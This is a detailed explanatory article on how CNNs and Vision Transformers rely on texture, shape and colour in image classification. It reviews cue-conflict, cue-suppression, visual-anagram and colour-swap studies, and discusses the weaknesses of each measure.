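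Standard training cuts out a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the image. A small rectangle from a jaguar photograph may contain many rosettes but no complete outline. Replacing the random crop with a fixed centre crop raised shape bias in all four CNNs tested. In ResNet-50, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, still well below half, and ImageNet accuracy dropped from 76.6% to 70.7%.

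The invented dataset suggests why random crops have this effect. Suppose cropping removes half of all cat outlines, from jaguars and other animals alike. A visible outline is still four times as common among jaguars, so its value as evidence is unchanged. But a missing outline is now much weaker evidence against a jaguar, because cropping is often the reason it is missing. Its contribution shrinks from −1.39 to −0.41, and the probability that a spotted object without an outline is a jaguar rises from 73% to 88%.

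Altering colours, blurring and adding noise had the opposite effect from cropping, presumably because they make colour and fine texture less reliable. Rotating images by quarter turns had almost no effect. The gains added up when the researchers combined the alterations. In the table, each row adds one change to the row above.

| Training of ResNet-50 (a CNN) | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
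| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Alterations to 75% of images, not 50% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as many training epochs | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The last network favours shape by this measure, but the measure excludes answers that match neither cue. Its answers matched the shape in 38.3% of the conflicting images and the texture in 23.3%, so more than a third matched neither. Increasing the network's use of shape also lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.5 percentage points, as expected if texture helps distinguish ImageNet's classes. Hermann and colleagues mention ImageNet's many dog breeds, which have similar bodies, and the four spotted cats are also hard to tell apart by shape.

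Other parts of the training mattered less. SimCLR, a method that learns without labels, produced a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary supervised training. But supervised training with SimCLR's image alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain most of the difference. A ResNet-50 that used local attention in place of convolution had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the matching CNN. Unlike in a ViT, each position in this network could attend only to a small neighbourhood, but the result suggests that attention alone doesn't make a classifier favour shape.

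### Cues over the course of training

A network's early preference for one cue can change during training, so the first cue it learns does not always prevent it from using others. One of the CNNs that Hermann and colleagues followed gave the most texture answers very early in training, and fewer as training continued.

A CLIP model built on a ViT shows a similar pattern. In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP with a ViT-B/16 at several points in training, from random initial weights to epoch 65. They paired images whose shape and texture conflicted with two captions, one naming the shape and the other the texture, and recorded which caption the model placed closer to the image. The preference for texture was strongest in the early epochs and then declined, while accuracy on a separate set of ordinary images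 kept rising. The model was also more sensitive to noise early in training.

The researchers suggest that all these changes come from one process, a shift from low-level texture to more abstract shape. Their evidence is the correlation between the curves, such as −0.737 between texture preference and accuracy. This is weak evidence, because any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate, even if they are unrelated. The study also followed only one model, and the two-caption test forces a choice even when the model recognises neither cue.

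Still, the decline in texture preference is consistent with how the gradient works. In the invented dataset, fitting the spots reduced the correction for the outline to 79 rather than zero, because spots alone still misclassified some images. Similarly, texture alone can't match every picture with its caption, so some error remains that the network can reduce by learning slower cues. With the brightened dogs, however, brightness always predicted the correct class, so the error could disappear before the network had learned anything else.

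In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained ViT-Tiny, a small supervised Vision Transformer, on ImageNet for 300 epochs. They applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the class token at different layers and epochs. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. They called a feature class-specific if it responded to one class more than twice as strongly as to any other.

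| Epoch | Active features | Class-specific features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 | 8% |
| 100 | 959 | 259 | 27% |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 | 31% |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 | 33% |

Most of the increase in the share came in the first 100 epochs. Even at the end, two thirds of the features did not belong to a single class. Some of these responded to a group of related classes, such as a family of animals, and their number rose from 0 at epoch 1 to 42 at epoch 300. Järve and colleagues also tracked which layer each feature was easiest to detect in. Features that moved tended to move towards earlier layers, mostly in the first part of training, and the deeper layers settled sooner than the shallow ones.

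These counts show the ViT's features becoming more closely aligned with its labels, as expected from the gradient. They don't show when a rosette feature appears or whether texture comes before shape, because the researchers did not sort features by visual cue. A feature that is active mainly for jaguars also does not necessarily raise the jaguar logit. Training included both random crops and colour changes, which had opposite effects on shape bias in Hermann and colleagues' CNNs, and their combined effect on this ViT is unknown.

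### People don't always learn the most predictive cue

The gradient formula implies that a network will learn any cue that predicts the label, provided the cue reaches the last layer and there is still error to reduce. Human learners are more selective. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people and a CNN, ResNet-50, to sort artificial figures into five categories. Each figure consisted of coloured patches grouped into segments. Its overall shape and a second cue each predicted the category. Depending on the experiment, the second cue was the position of one coloured patch, the colour of one segment, the average patch size or the colour of the whole figure.

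In one version, the second cue predicted the class of every training image, while shape did so for only 80%. The researchers then tested people on figures that had the second cue but no coherent shape. For patch position, segment colour and patch size, average accuracy was between 18% and 24%, and guessing would give 20%, so the 25 participants in each of these experiments had, on average, learned nothing about the second cue. The exception was overall colour, which 13 of 25 people relied on when it was as predictive as shape, and 18 of 25 when it was more predictive.

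The CNN did the reverse and relied almost entirely on the second cue when that cue was more predictive. Neither kind of learner matched an ideal statistical model, which learned both cues in parallel.

Distraction by shape was only part of people's difficulty. In another experiment by Malhotra and colleagues, no shape predicted the category. The CNN learned all four of the other cues. Participants reached 98.67% accuracy with overall colour and 52.40% with patch size, but stayed at chance with segment colour and patch position. Telling a new group which cue to use, showing each figure for three seconds instead of one and offering a larger bonus didn't help with segment colour or patch position. The researchers suspect limits on working memory, because a person has to check several segments and remember which colour goes with which category.

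Adults also come to such a task after a lifetime of recognising things by shape, which the CNN lacked. To try to compensate, the researchers started from a CNN trained on images designed to favour shape and froze all but the last of its 50 layers. It still relied on the other cue whenever that cue was the better predictor.

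## Do Vision Transformers classify by texture or by shape?

Vision Transformers use both texture and shape. Which cue seems to dominate depends on how the network was trained and which test is used. Most published answers come from the cue-conflict test, which Geirhos and colleagues designed for CNNs. Each of its 1,280 images combines the shape of one class with the texture of another, as the leopard-print sofa does, but in the test the source of each cue is known.

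### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos and colleagues first tested four CNNs on black silhouettes and edge drawings of objects, and the networks did far worse than people. The CNNs may have needed the missing texture, or they may have coped badly with any picture unlike their training photographs. To avoid this ambiguity, the researchers made images in which objects had a natural-looking texture from a different class.

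They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, divided evenly among 16 broad categories such as cat, elephant, chair and bottle. The texture for an animal was typically a patch of skin or fur, while the texture for bottles was a picture full of bottles. They used only pictures that all four CNNs classified correctly, so each object and texture was recognisable on its own.

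They then blended pairs of pictures by style transfer, a method that relies on a trained CNN. Let Fᵢ(p) be the response of the CNN's filter i at position p. These responses record which patterns occur where, and style transfer uses them to represent the content of a photograph. To represent a texture, it multiplies the responses of each pair of filters and adds up the products over all positions:

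Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢ(p) Fⱼ(p)

The sum records which patterns occur together but not where, so rearranging the positions doesn't change it. This fits the definition of texture as a pattern that survives shuffling. Style transfer adjusts the pixels of a new image until its responses resemble those of, say, a cat photograph and its sums resemble those of elephant skin. People still call the result a cat, but a standard ResNet-50 gave it a 63.9% probability of "Indian elephant", with a lemur and a black swan as the next most probable classes.

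To score a network, the researchers convert its 1,000 classes into the 16 categories and count two kinds of answer:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network assigns 180 of the 1,280 images to the shape's category, 620 to the texture's category, and the remaining 480 to other categories. Its shape bias is 180/(180 + 620), or 22.5%, because the score leaves out the 480 images that match neither shape nor texture.

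Ten people took the same test in a laboratory. They saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by visual noise, and had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50. The other CNNs ranged from 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet).

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, keeps most of the shapes but makes local texture useless for predicting the class. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%. The architecture was unchanged, so a CNN can learn to favour shape when texture in its training data doesn't predict the class. However, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%.

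### ViTs lean further towards shape

If a ViT trained on far more data than a CNN, differences between them may come from the data rather than the architecture. To reduce this problem, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, compared four ViTs with a version of ResNet-50 trained on the same two datasets, ImageNet-21k and then standard ImageNet. The ViTs had a higher shape bias on the cue-conflict images. Naseer and colleagues also found that ViTs were less biased towards texture than CNNs, and reported that a ViT trained on stylised images could recognise shapes about as well as people do.

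Training ViTs and CNNs on the same data doesn't fully isolate the effect of architecture, because the models can still differ in size. Even the smaller ViTs that Tuli and colleagues used have about 86 million parameters, more than three times as many as a standard ResNet-50. Hermann and colleagues also found that a ResNet-50 with local attention was no more shape-biased than the matching CNN, which is another reason to be cautious about attributing shape bias to architecture.

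Tuli and colleagues also asked whether ViTs make the same mistakes as people. Two classifiers that are usually right will often agree by chance, so the researchers used Cohen's κ, which corrects for this. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the expected agreement is

c(expected) = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

and

κ = (c(observed) − c(expected)) / (1 − c(expected))

For example, if a person is right on 80% of images and a network is right on 60%, they would both be right or both be wrong on 56% of images by chance. If the observed figure is 67%, κ is (0.67 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or 0.25.

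By this measure, the ViTs were closer to people than the CNN was. They were also closer in which categories they tended to misclassify. But the CNN was closer to people when Tuli and colleagues compared which categories were mistaken for which, across all 240 possible confusions. A shape-bias score can't show this because it only counts errors that match the texture.

A higher shape bias doesn't necessarily make a network's errors more like people's. Further training on blurred, recoloured and otherwise altered photographs raised the shape bias of both the CNN and the ViT, but it made the CNN's errors less like people's and had no significant effect on the ViT's.

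Three ViTs from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, showed no consistent preference for shape over texture on the cue-conflict images, although researchers have often expected CLIP's training on captions to encourage a focus on shape. In models that pass a vision network's output to a language model, Gavrikov and colleagues moved shape bias from 49% to 72% by changing only the prompt, so shape bias in these models does not depend on the weights alone.

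### What the score leaves out

The OpenCLIP result comes from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argues that the test is unreliable. One of its objections is that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network recognises either the shape or the texture. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a network that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

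The ratio can also rise when a network gets worse. Kim and colleagues stored the weights of several CNNs at progressively lower numerical precision. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet fell while their shape bias rose. On separate images that presented shape and texture one at a time, the same CNNs became worse at recognising both. Presumably the lower precision harmed texture recognition more than shape recognition on the cue-conflict images, which raised the share of shape answers without improving shape recognition.

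Answers that match neither cue cause another problem. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and rabbits aren't among the 16 categories, the usual scoring takes the network's highest-ranked category from the list instead. That may be "cat", which then counts as a shape or texture answer. Kim and colleagues measured this effect in CNNs trained on ImageNet. With all 1,000 classes available, the networks' answers matched the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21% on average. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30% for the same networks and images. Based on these averages, the share of shape answers among those matching either cue rises from 16% to 40%.

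The cue-conflict images also vary in how strongly each cue comes through, because style transfer doesn't control this, and some mixtures nearly erase one cue. In one example from Kim and colleagues, elephant skin makes a keyboard's shape unrecognisable. They asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures in separate tasks and measured agreement with Fleiss' κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. It was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Geirhos and colleagues had already noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and CNNs.

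Some of the apparent texture also contains shape. Burgert and colleagues point to an image of a boat with a chair texture in which parts of chairs are still visible, so a network that classifies it as a chair might be responding to those parts. Style transfer also covers the whole picture, including the background, so the texture occupies more of the image than the object does. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

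More fundamentally, Burgert and colleagues object that a forced choice between texture and shape measures which one a model prefers, not how much it relies on each. The test also doesn't account for colour, which style transfer carries over along with the texture.

These problems make it risky to treat 22% as the fraction of ResNet-50's decisions that depend on shape. Comparing two networks on the same images is safer, though it can still mislead if one network recognises far fewer of the cues. The ViTs' lead in Tuli and colleagues' study is therefore still informative, but it doesn't establish that ViTs process shape well.

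### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They used 50 photographs from each of the 16 categories and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They applied the operations introduced earlier: a 3 × 3 shuffle for overall shape, a 6 × 6 shuffle for local shape, a bilateral filter for texture and greyscale for colour. Twenty people classified the same images, this time by choosing from written category names in alphabetical order, with an extra button for unclear pictures.

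| Accuracy kept after | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothing | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training (CNN) | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training (CNN) | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (CNN) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
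| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

(Swin is a ViT that restricts attention to small windows and shifts them between layers.)

The basic ResNet-50 kept 79.5% of its accuracy when the filter smoothed away texture, but only 27.6% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and aren't inherently biased towards texture. The ViT also lost far more accuracy from the shuffle than from the filter.

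The operations in that comparison differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' indices, the 6 × 6 shuffle removes most of the shape, while a filter nearly identical to the one used in the comparison leaves about half of the texture. A stronger filter might have reduced the networks' performance more, so the results don't show how much more a ViT relies on shape than on texture.

Comparing networks under the same operation avoids this problem. After the 6 × 6 shuffle, modern training raised ResNet-50's retained accuracy by 34 percentage points, and the ViT's was only about 2 points higher than the modern ResNet-50's. The ViT had a clearer lead over the modern ResNet-50 when texture was scarce, with 92.1% against 86.7%, but ConvNeXtV2, another CNN, did just as well as the ViT. Modern training wasn't enough for every CNN, as EfficientNet's retained accuracy after the 6 × 6 shuffle was only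 24.0%.

A network that keeps more accuracy after an image is shuffled depends less on the arrangement of the pieces. In this sense, the ViTs relied less on shape than the basic ResNet-50 did, although ViTs tend to have a higher shape bias. The two results are compatible, since a network can favour shape when it conflicts with texture and still classify well from fragments. Another possible explanation is that modern training, which often blanks out or mixes parts of images, prepared networks for the artificial seams that shuffling creates. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected their results.

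The CLIP model was closest to people overall, within about 3 percentage points for every operation. Colour mattered least to every network in the table and hardly at all to people. These are averages over broad categories, and Burgert and colleagues chose mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 classified with the highest confidence. Such images probably contain several good cues, so losing one matters less than it would in a harder image.

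#### Natural, medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues then applied the same approach to 15 datasets, five from each of three fields. This part of the study used only ResNet-50, so it describes a CNN. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, the researchers rescaled each result:

(accuracy with the cue suppressed − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

With ten equally common classes, chance accuracy is 10%, so a drop from 90% to 50% gives (50 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.5, meaning the network keeps half of its above-chance accuracy.

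On natural photographs, the CNNs depended most on local shape, and removing texture or colour reduced their performance only slightly. On most of the medical datasets, removing colour greatly reduced performance, as one might expect for tasks such as identifying stained tissue or skin lesions. The exception was a set of chest X-rays, which were already grey. Removing texture reduced performance moderately for tissue and blood cells but had little effect for retinas and skin.

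Networks trained on satellite and aerial images relied most on texture. Many of the classes in these images, such as fields and residential areas, are large surfaces with repeated patterns and no single outline. Colour also mattered, probably because it varies with the type of land. All these networks had the same architecture, so the differences must come mainly from the images, the labels and the training. Some of the networks for natural photographs started from ImageNet weights, while the medical and satellite networks started from scratch. However, Burgert and colleagues report that networks trained from scratch on natural photographs relied on local shape even more.

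When two cues were removed at once from the natural photographs, accuracy was highest with only shape left and lower with only texture. With only colour, the CNNs could recognise almost nothing. Texture was therefore useful on its own, even though the networks could often do without it.

### The same pieces, arranged as two animals

A network that recognises a head or a paw uses shape, but it may still ignore how the parts fit together. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, using pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

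An image generator produced the pairs. It starts with noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a description. For each pair, it made two predictions at every step, one for turning the current picture into the first animal and one for turning a rearranged copy into the second. The researchers put the second prediction back into the original order and added it to the first, so the image gradually came to match both descriptions.

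The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs for which a network classifies both pictures correctly. There are nine categories, so random guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81, or about 1.2%. A network that ignored arrangement would give the same answer to both pictures and score zero.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks, including these:

| Network | Training | Configural Shape Score |
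|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 (CNN) | Class labels | 1.4% |
| ResNet-50 (CNN) | Class labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 (ViT) | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images and captions | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 (ViT) | Images and captions | 77.8% |

SigLIP and EVA-CLIP are relatives of CLIP, and DINOv2 is a later version of DINO. The best networks approached human performance. The supervised ViT-B/16 and SigLIP's ViT-B/16 have the same basic design and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%), but their scores for using the arrangement of parts differ by 54 percentage points. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a ViT can use that arrangement.

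The supervised ViT's lead over ResNet-50 is much less certain and could easily be due to chance. All the scores in the table are consistent with a test of 72 pairs, which would mean the ViT solved 17 and ResNet-50 solved 12.

Rearranging the pieces creates new patterns where their edges meet, and a network might use those patterns without recognising the whole animal. BagNets provide a check on this because they are good at using small local patterns and can't use anything else. The three that Doshi and colleagues tested scored only between 1.4% and 5.5%. The researchers also limited each patch in DINOv2 to attending to patches at most one or two steps away. The score dropped sharply when they did this in the middle layers, which suggests that DINOv2 needed information from distant parts of the picture.

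Training on stylised images greatly increased the shape bias of CNNs but had little or no effect on their Configural Shape Score. Across all networks, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The Configural Shape Score predicted several other abilities better than shape bias did. For example, it had a correlation of 0.81 with robustness to noise, compared with 0.62 for shape bias, and 0.76 with a preference for foreground over background, compared with 0.32 for shape bias.

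The pictures look like simple paintings in black paint on a grey background, which complicates the comparison of training methods. The training data for caption-trained networks probably included many paintings from the web, whereas ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, so some of the supervised ViT's errors may come from the unfamiliar style. High-scoring networks also tend to have trained on larger and more varied collections, so the results can't separate the effect of captions from that of the images paired with them.

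### Pure cues and random surfaces

Kim and colleagues proposed their own replacement for the cue-conflict test. They chose ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that people recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. They then made images containing only the relevant cue. For each image, they ranked all the network's classes by logit and found the position r of the correct one. A network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r over N images:

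sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/r

If the correct class ranks first, second and hundredth for three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Shape and texture get separate scores, so a network can do well on both.

By this measure, a standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, almost an even split, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. The three OpenCLIP ViTs and three DINOv2 ViTs all preferred shape. More accurate networks were generally more sensitive to both cues, which is evidence against treating the use of texture as a flaw that training should remove. Swin and CMT, which combines attention with convolution, were more sensitive to shape than plain ViTs.

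This test measures shape and texture on different classes, so a network that recognises a clock from its outline more easily than a strawberry from its surface will appear biased towards shape, even if it has no general bias. Kim and colleagues judged the test partly by whether it gave the results they expected from each training method, and those expectations could be wrong.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* used probes on the internal representations of 25 ViTs to separate object patches from background patches. Most of the probes still worked well when random textures or colours replaced the original surfaces.

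Random surfaces didn't rule out every shortcut. The researchers found that, given the true boundaries, choosing the region of typical object size was right 94.4% of the time, so they added harder images. In one set, a random shape was surrounded by background and often lay away from the centre of the picture. In another, a curved line divided the image into a convex region and a concave one, and the convex region counted as the object.

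| Correct patches | BEiT-3-L | CLIP-L | AugReg-B | Best simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| Random surfaces | 98.6% | 96.6% | 89.8% | 94.4% |
| Surrounded random shapes | 98.6% | 96.1% | 86.5% | 72.1% |
| Convex regions | 73.0% | 68.5% | 60.8% | 55.0% |

BEiT-3-L learned from images with missing patches and from text before further training on ImageNet labels. On surrounded shapes, even AugReg-B, an improved version of the original supervised ViT-B/16, beat the simple rules by a wide margin, so its activations contain shape information that doesn't depend on natural textures. But its performance fell much more than that of the other two models when the surfaces changed. Models trained for object recognition were generally the least robust, although the DeiT III family did better than the rest. None of the 25 models showed a clear tendency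 to treat symmetrical regions as objects.

Even so, a ViT may encode where a spotted cat's outline is and still choose "jaguar" mainly because of its coat.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered images so that they lost most of their texture and kept some of their edges, while a CNN still labelled them correctly. A small ViT recognised these images less well than a second CNN did, after allowing for the two models' different accuracy on clean images. Borji had expected the opposite because earlier studies found that ViTs favour shape. But he did not measure this ViT's shape bias, and the surviving edges were badly degraded, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that every ViT can recognise a damaged outline.

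### Which conclusions hold across the tests?

Training has a large effect on which cues a model uses in every kind of test. Training on stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, and modern training more than doubled its accuracy on finely shuffled images. Two ViTs with the same basic design but different training had Configural Shape Scores of 24% and 78%. In the probe tests, supervised ViTs were less robust to new surfaces than ViTs trained in other ways.

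The evidence that ViTs have an advantage over CNNs is less consistent. ViTs do better on the cue-conflict test, even when both are trained on the same data. However, a well-trained CNN does about as well as a supervised ViT on the suppression test, and the supervised ViT is barely ahead of ResNet-50 on the anagram test. Attention lets a network compare distant parts of an image, but training on class labels doesn't seem to make the network use that ability fully.

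ViTs trained with captions are the closest to people in both the suppression and anagram tests, but they don't consistently prefer shape in the cue-conflict test. This may be due to flaws in the test's images. It is also consistent with a network that uses both shape and texture well, since it wouldn't need to favour shape whenever the two conflict.

"Shape" covers several abilities, such as separating an object from its background, recognising a paw, and combining parts into a whole animal. A ViT can do one of these well without doing the others well. This is why stylised training can raise a CNN's shape bias without improving its Configural Shape Score.

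The cue-conflict and suppression tests are much weaker evidence of how a ViT recognises a jaguar. They use 16 broad categories, such as cat and chair, which a rough outline is often enough to tell apart. Jaguars and leopards have similar outlines, and the pattern of rosettes on their coats is one of the clearest differences between them. A ViT with a high shape bias on broad categories could still depend almost entirely on the rosettes to distinguish the two cats.

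## Which classes depend on colour, and which on texture or shape?

A network can keep almost all its average accuracy without colour and still fail on particular classes. The ViT that kept 97.7% of its accuracy in greyscale was tested on 16 broad categories. If one category had accounted for the whole loss, its accuracy would have fallen by about 37%. Over ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the same average loss could mean that the network failed completely on 23 classes and recognised the rest as well as before. The 16 categories also include no foods, which are among the classes that lose the most accuracy without colour.

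Nearly all the class-by-class measurements come from CNNs. They are still relevant to ViTs because the last-layer gradient that ties a cue to a class has the same form in both architectures and depends on the photographs and labels. The size of each effect may well differ between the two.

### Removing colour and changing it

Greyscale conversion preserves lightness, outlines and surface patterns, so a lemon is still paler than a plum. Hue rotation keeps the image in colour but shifts every hue by the same angle around the colour wheel, so a 120° rotation turns red into green and green into blue. It doesn't change greys, because they have no hue. *The Shape of Events* (2026) tests nine models on images with hues rotated in steps of 36°.

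*Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020) reports that CNNs were most accurate on images with the right colours, less accurate in greyscale and least accurate with the wrong colours. People showed the same order, but with much smaller gaps. Treating colour as evidence that adds to a class's log-odds explains the order. A grey lemon only lacks the yellow that supports "lemon", while an orange-coloured lemon lacks the yellow and also has a colour that supports "orange".

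Converting images to greyscale doesn't remove everything a network encodes about colour either. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) trained probes on the activations of five networks, including CLIP and DINOv2 ViTs, to name an object's typical colour from greyscale images. For all five networks, the probes were less accurate than with colour images but still beat the 13.98% expected from always naming the most common colour. The images had equalised brightness, so the probes are less likely to have relied on lightness. Presumably the networks recognise a banana by its other properties, from which a probe could infer yellow. As with any probe, this doesn't show that the class label depends on the inferred colour.

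*Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) tested a ViT on ImageNet photographs that were turned greyscale, had their hues rotated by 120° or 240°, or had every hue changed to red, green or blue. Recolouring the whole photograph lowered the ViT's accuracy, but recolouring objects had no effect on DETR, a transformer that finds and names objects in a scene. The two models were tested on different images and tasks. DETR had to recognise everyday categories such as bears, buses and giraffes, while the ViT had to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, many of which look alike. The different results may therefore be due to the labels as much as the networks.

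### Lemons, lifeboats and school buses

Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, converted ImageNet's validation images to greyscale and classified them again with GoogLeNet, a CNN. They reported how the results changed for groups of related classes and for some individual classes.

| Group or class | Change in greyscale (percentage points) |
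|---|---|
| Dishes | −67 |
| Fruits | −60 |
| Vegetables | −43 |
| Wheeled vehicles | −3 |
| Electronic equipment | 0 |
| Seats | 0 |
| Lifeboats | −84 |
| Tennis balls | −58 |
| Jack-o'-lanterns | −48 |
| Lipsticks | −42 |

The CNN mostly confused the grey food with things outside its group, such as tableware, cookware, fungi and fish. Confusions within a group don't count as errors in the group figures, so a lemon labelled "orange" is still a correctly recognised fruit. By the same rule, a grey jaguar labelled "leopard" would count as a correct big cat. The losses for single classes could be larger than those for their groups. (The paper calls its measure precision, the share of images placed in a group that belong there, but fruit labelled as tableware lowers recall, the share of a group's images that the network finds. It is not entirely clear which of these the figures describe.)

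Alsallakh and colleagues found that the artefacts the CNN still recognised in greyscale varied strongly in colour across the training photographs, whereas lifeboats and tennis balls each had a particular colour. The gradient formula predicts this pattern, since no single colour sets chairs, for example, apart from the rest of the data. The CNN relied on colour even for some objects whose shape would have been enough to identify them.

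School buses and minivans make a closer comparison, since both are boxes on wheels. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, first looked for the smallest part of each picture that a CNN called VGG16 needed. Their method multiplies the picture x by a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every colour channel of every pixel, and adjusts the mask to minimise

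mismatch(m · x) + λ Σ m

The mismatch is small if the masked picture still gets the original label, and the second term removes whatever isn't needed for that label. A further constraint lets a unit in the network respond to the masked picture only if it responded to the original at the same place, which prevents the masking from creating false evidence. The result for minivans was mainly edges without consistent colour, while yellow dominated the result for school buses.

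Wagner and colleagues then exchanged the colour channels in two ways. A yellow pixel has high red and green values and a low blue value, so the two exchanges turn it magenta or cyan. An average of 8.3% of the 42 school buses that VGG16 had classified correctly kept their label, compared with 83.3% of the 21 minivans. In 80 ImageNet classes, at least three quarters of the correctly classified images lost their correct label.

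The samples are small, and the exchange didn't alter every vehicle equally. White, grey and black pixels have equal values in all three colour channels, so exchanging the values changes nothing. If many of the minivans were white or silver, the exchange barely altered them. Even so, the masks and the exchange both indicate that this CNN depended on yellow for school buses.

### Which textures point to which classes?

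For texture, researchers can do the opposite and show a network a surface without an object. In *Explorations in Texture Learning*, Hoak and McDaniel tested a CNN, ResNet-50, on 5,640 pictures from a collection of 47 kinds of texture, such as bubbly, scaly and striped. They measured the strength of the link between a texture and a class as the share of that texture's pictures that the CNN assigned to the class.

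Some strong links are what a person would expect. The CNN labelled 73.1% of honeycombed textures "honeycomb", though the pictures also showed things such as bathroom tiles. It labelled 38.1% of striped textures "zebra" and 16.9% "tiger". ResNet-152, a larger network, labelled 42.6% of them "zebra" and almost the same share as the first network "tiger".

Other links are strong but unexpected. Dotted and polka-dotted textures were each classified as "bib" about a quarter of the time. Hoak and McDaniel checked some of ImageNet's training photographs and easily found bibs with dots. Bibs don't have to have dots, but dots were apparently common enough in the class to become linked to it.

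The researchers also found that some expected links were missing. The CNN most often classified scaly textures, including what looked like fish and reptile scales, as "honeycomb" (13.5%), and no fish or reptile was among its three most frequent answers. It may recognise those animals by shape or colour, or their scales may vary too much for one texture to represent them.

The results are weak evidence about spotted cats. None appears among the three leading classes for any of the 47 textures, but the collection has no category for ringed spots on fur, like the jaguar's, and polka dots on cloth are a poor substitute.

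A network also must assign every image to one of its 1,000 classes, even when none fits. "Velvet" is among the three most frequent predictions for 19 of the 47 textures, including marbled, grooved and wrinkled ones, so it seems to serve as a general label for close-up surfaces. A class's raw share of the predictions for a texture therefore doesn't show whether the class is linked to that texture in particular or is a general label.

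The Texture Association Value, which Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel introduced in *Err on the Side of Texture*, corrects for this. For texture t and class c, it is

P(c given t) × (1 − H(t)) × P(t given c) × (1 − H(c))

The first probability is the earlier share. P(t given c) is the proportion of texture pictures labelled c that show texture t, which would be low for velvet. H is entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread, and the formula only makes sense if H is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. H(t) is high if pictures of texture t are spread over many classes, and H(c) is high if the pictures labelled c show many textures.

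The researchers computed these values from 362,880 synthetic pictures of 56 textures. A ResNet-50 classified more than 25,000 of them with at least 96% confidence. This shows that texture alone can produce a confident label, though only about 7% of the pictures reached that confidence.

#### From isolated textures to real photographs

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel identified the texture in an ordinary photograph by comparing the network's class probabilities for the photograph with each texture's row of association values. They chose the texture whose row was most similar. They called the most common texture in each class its dominant texture. Across eight CNNs, accuracy was up to about 67 percentage points higher for photographs with their class's dominant texture than for the others.

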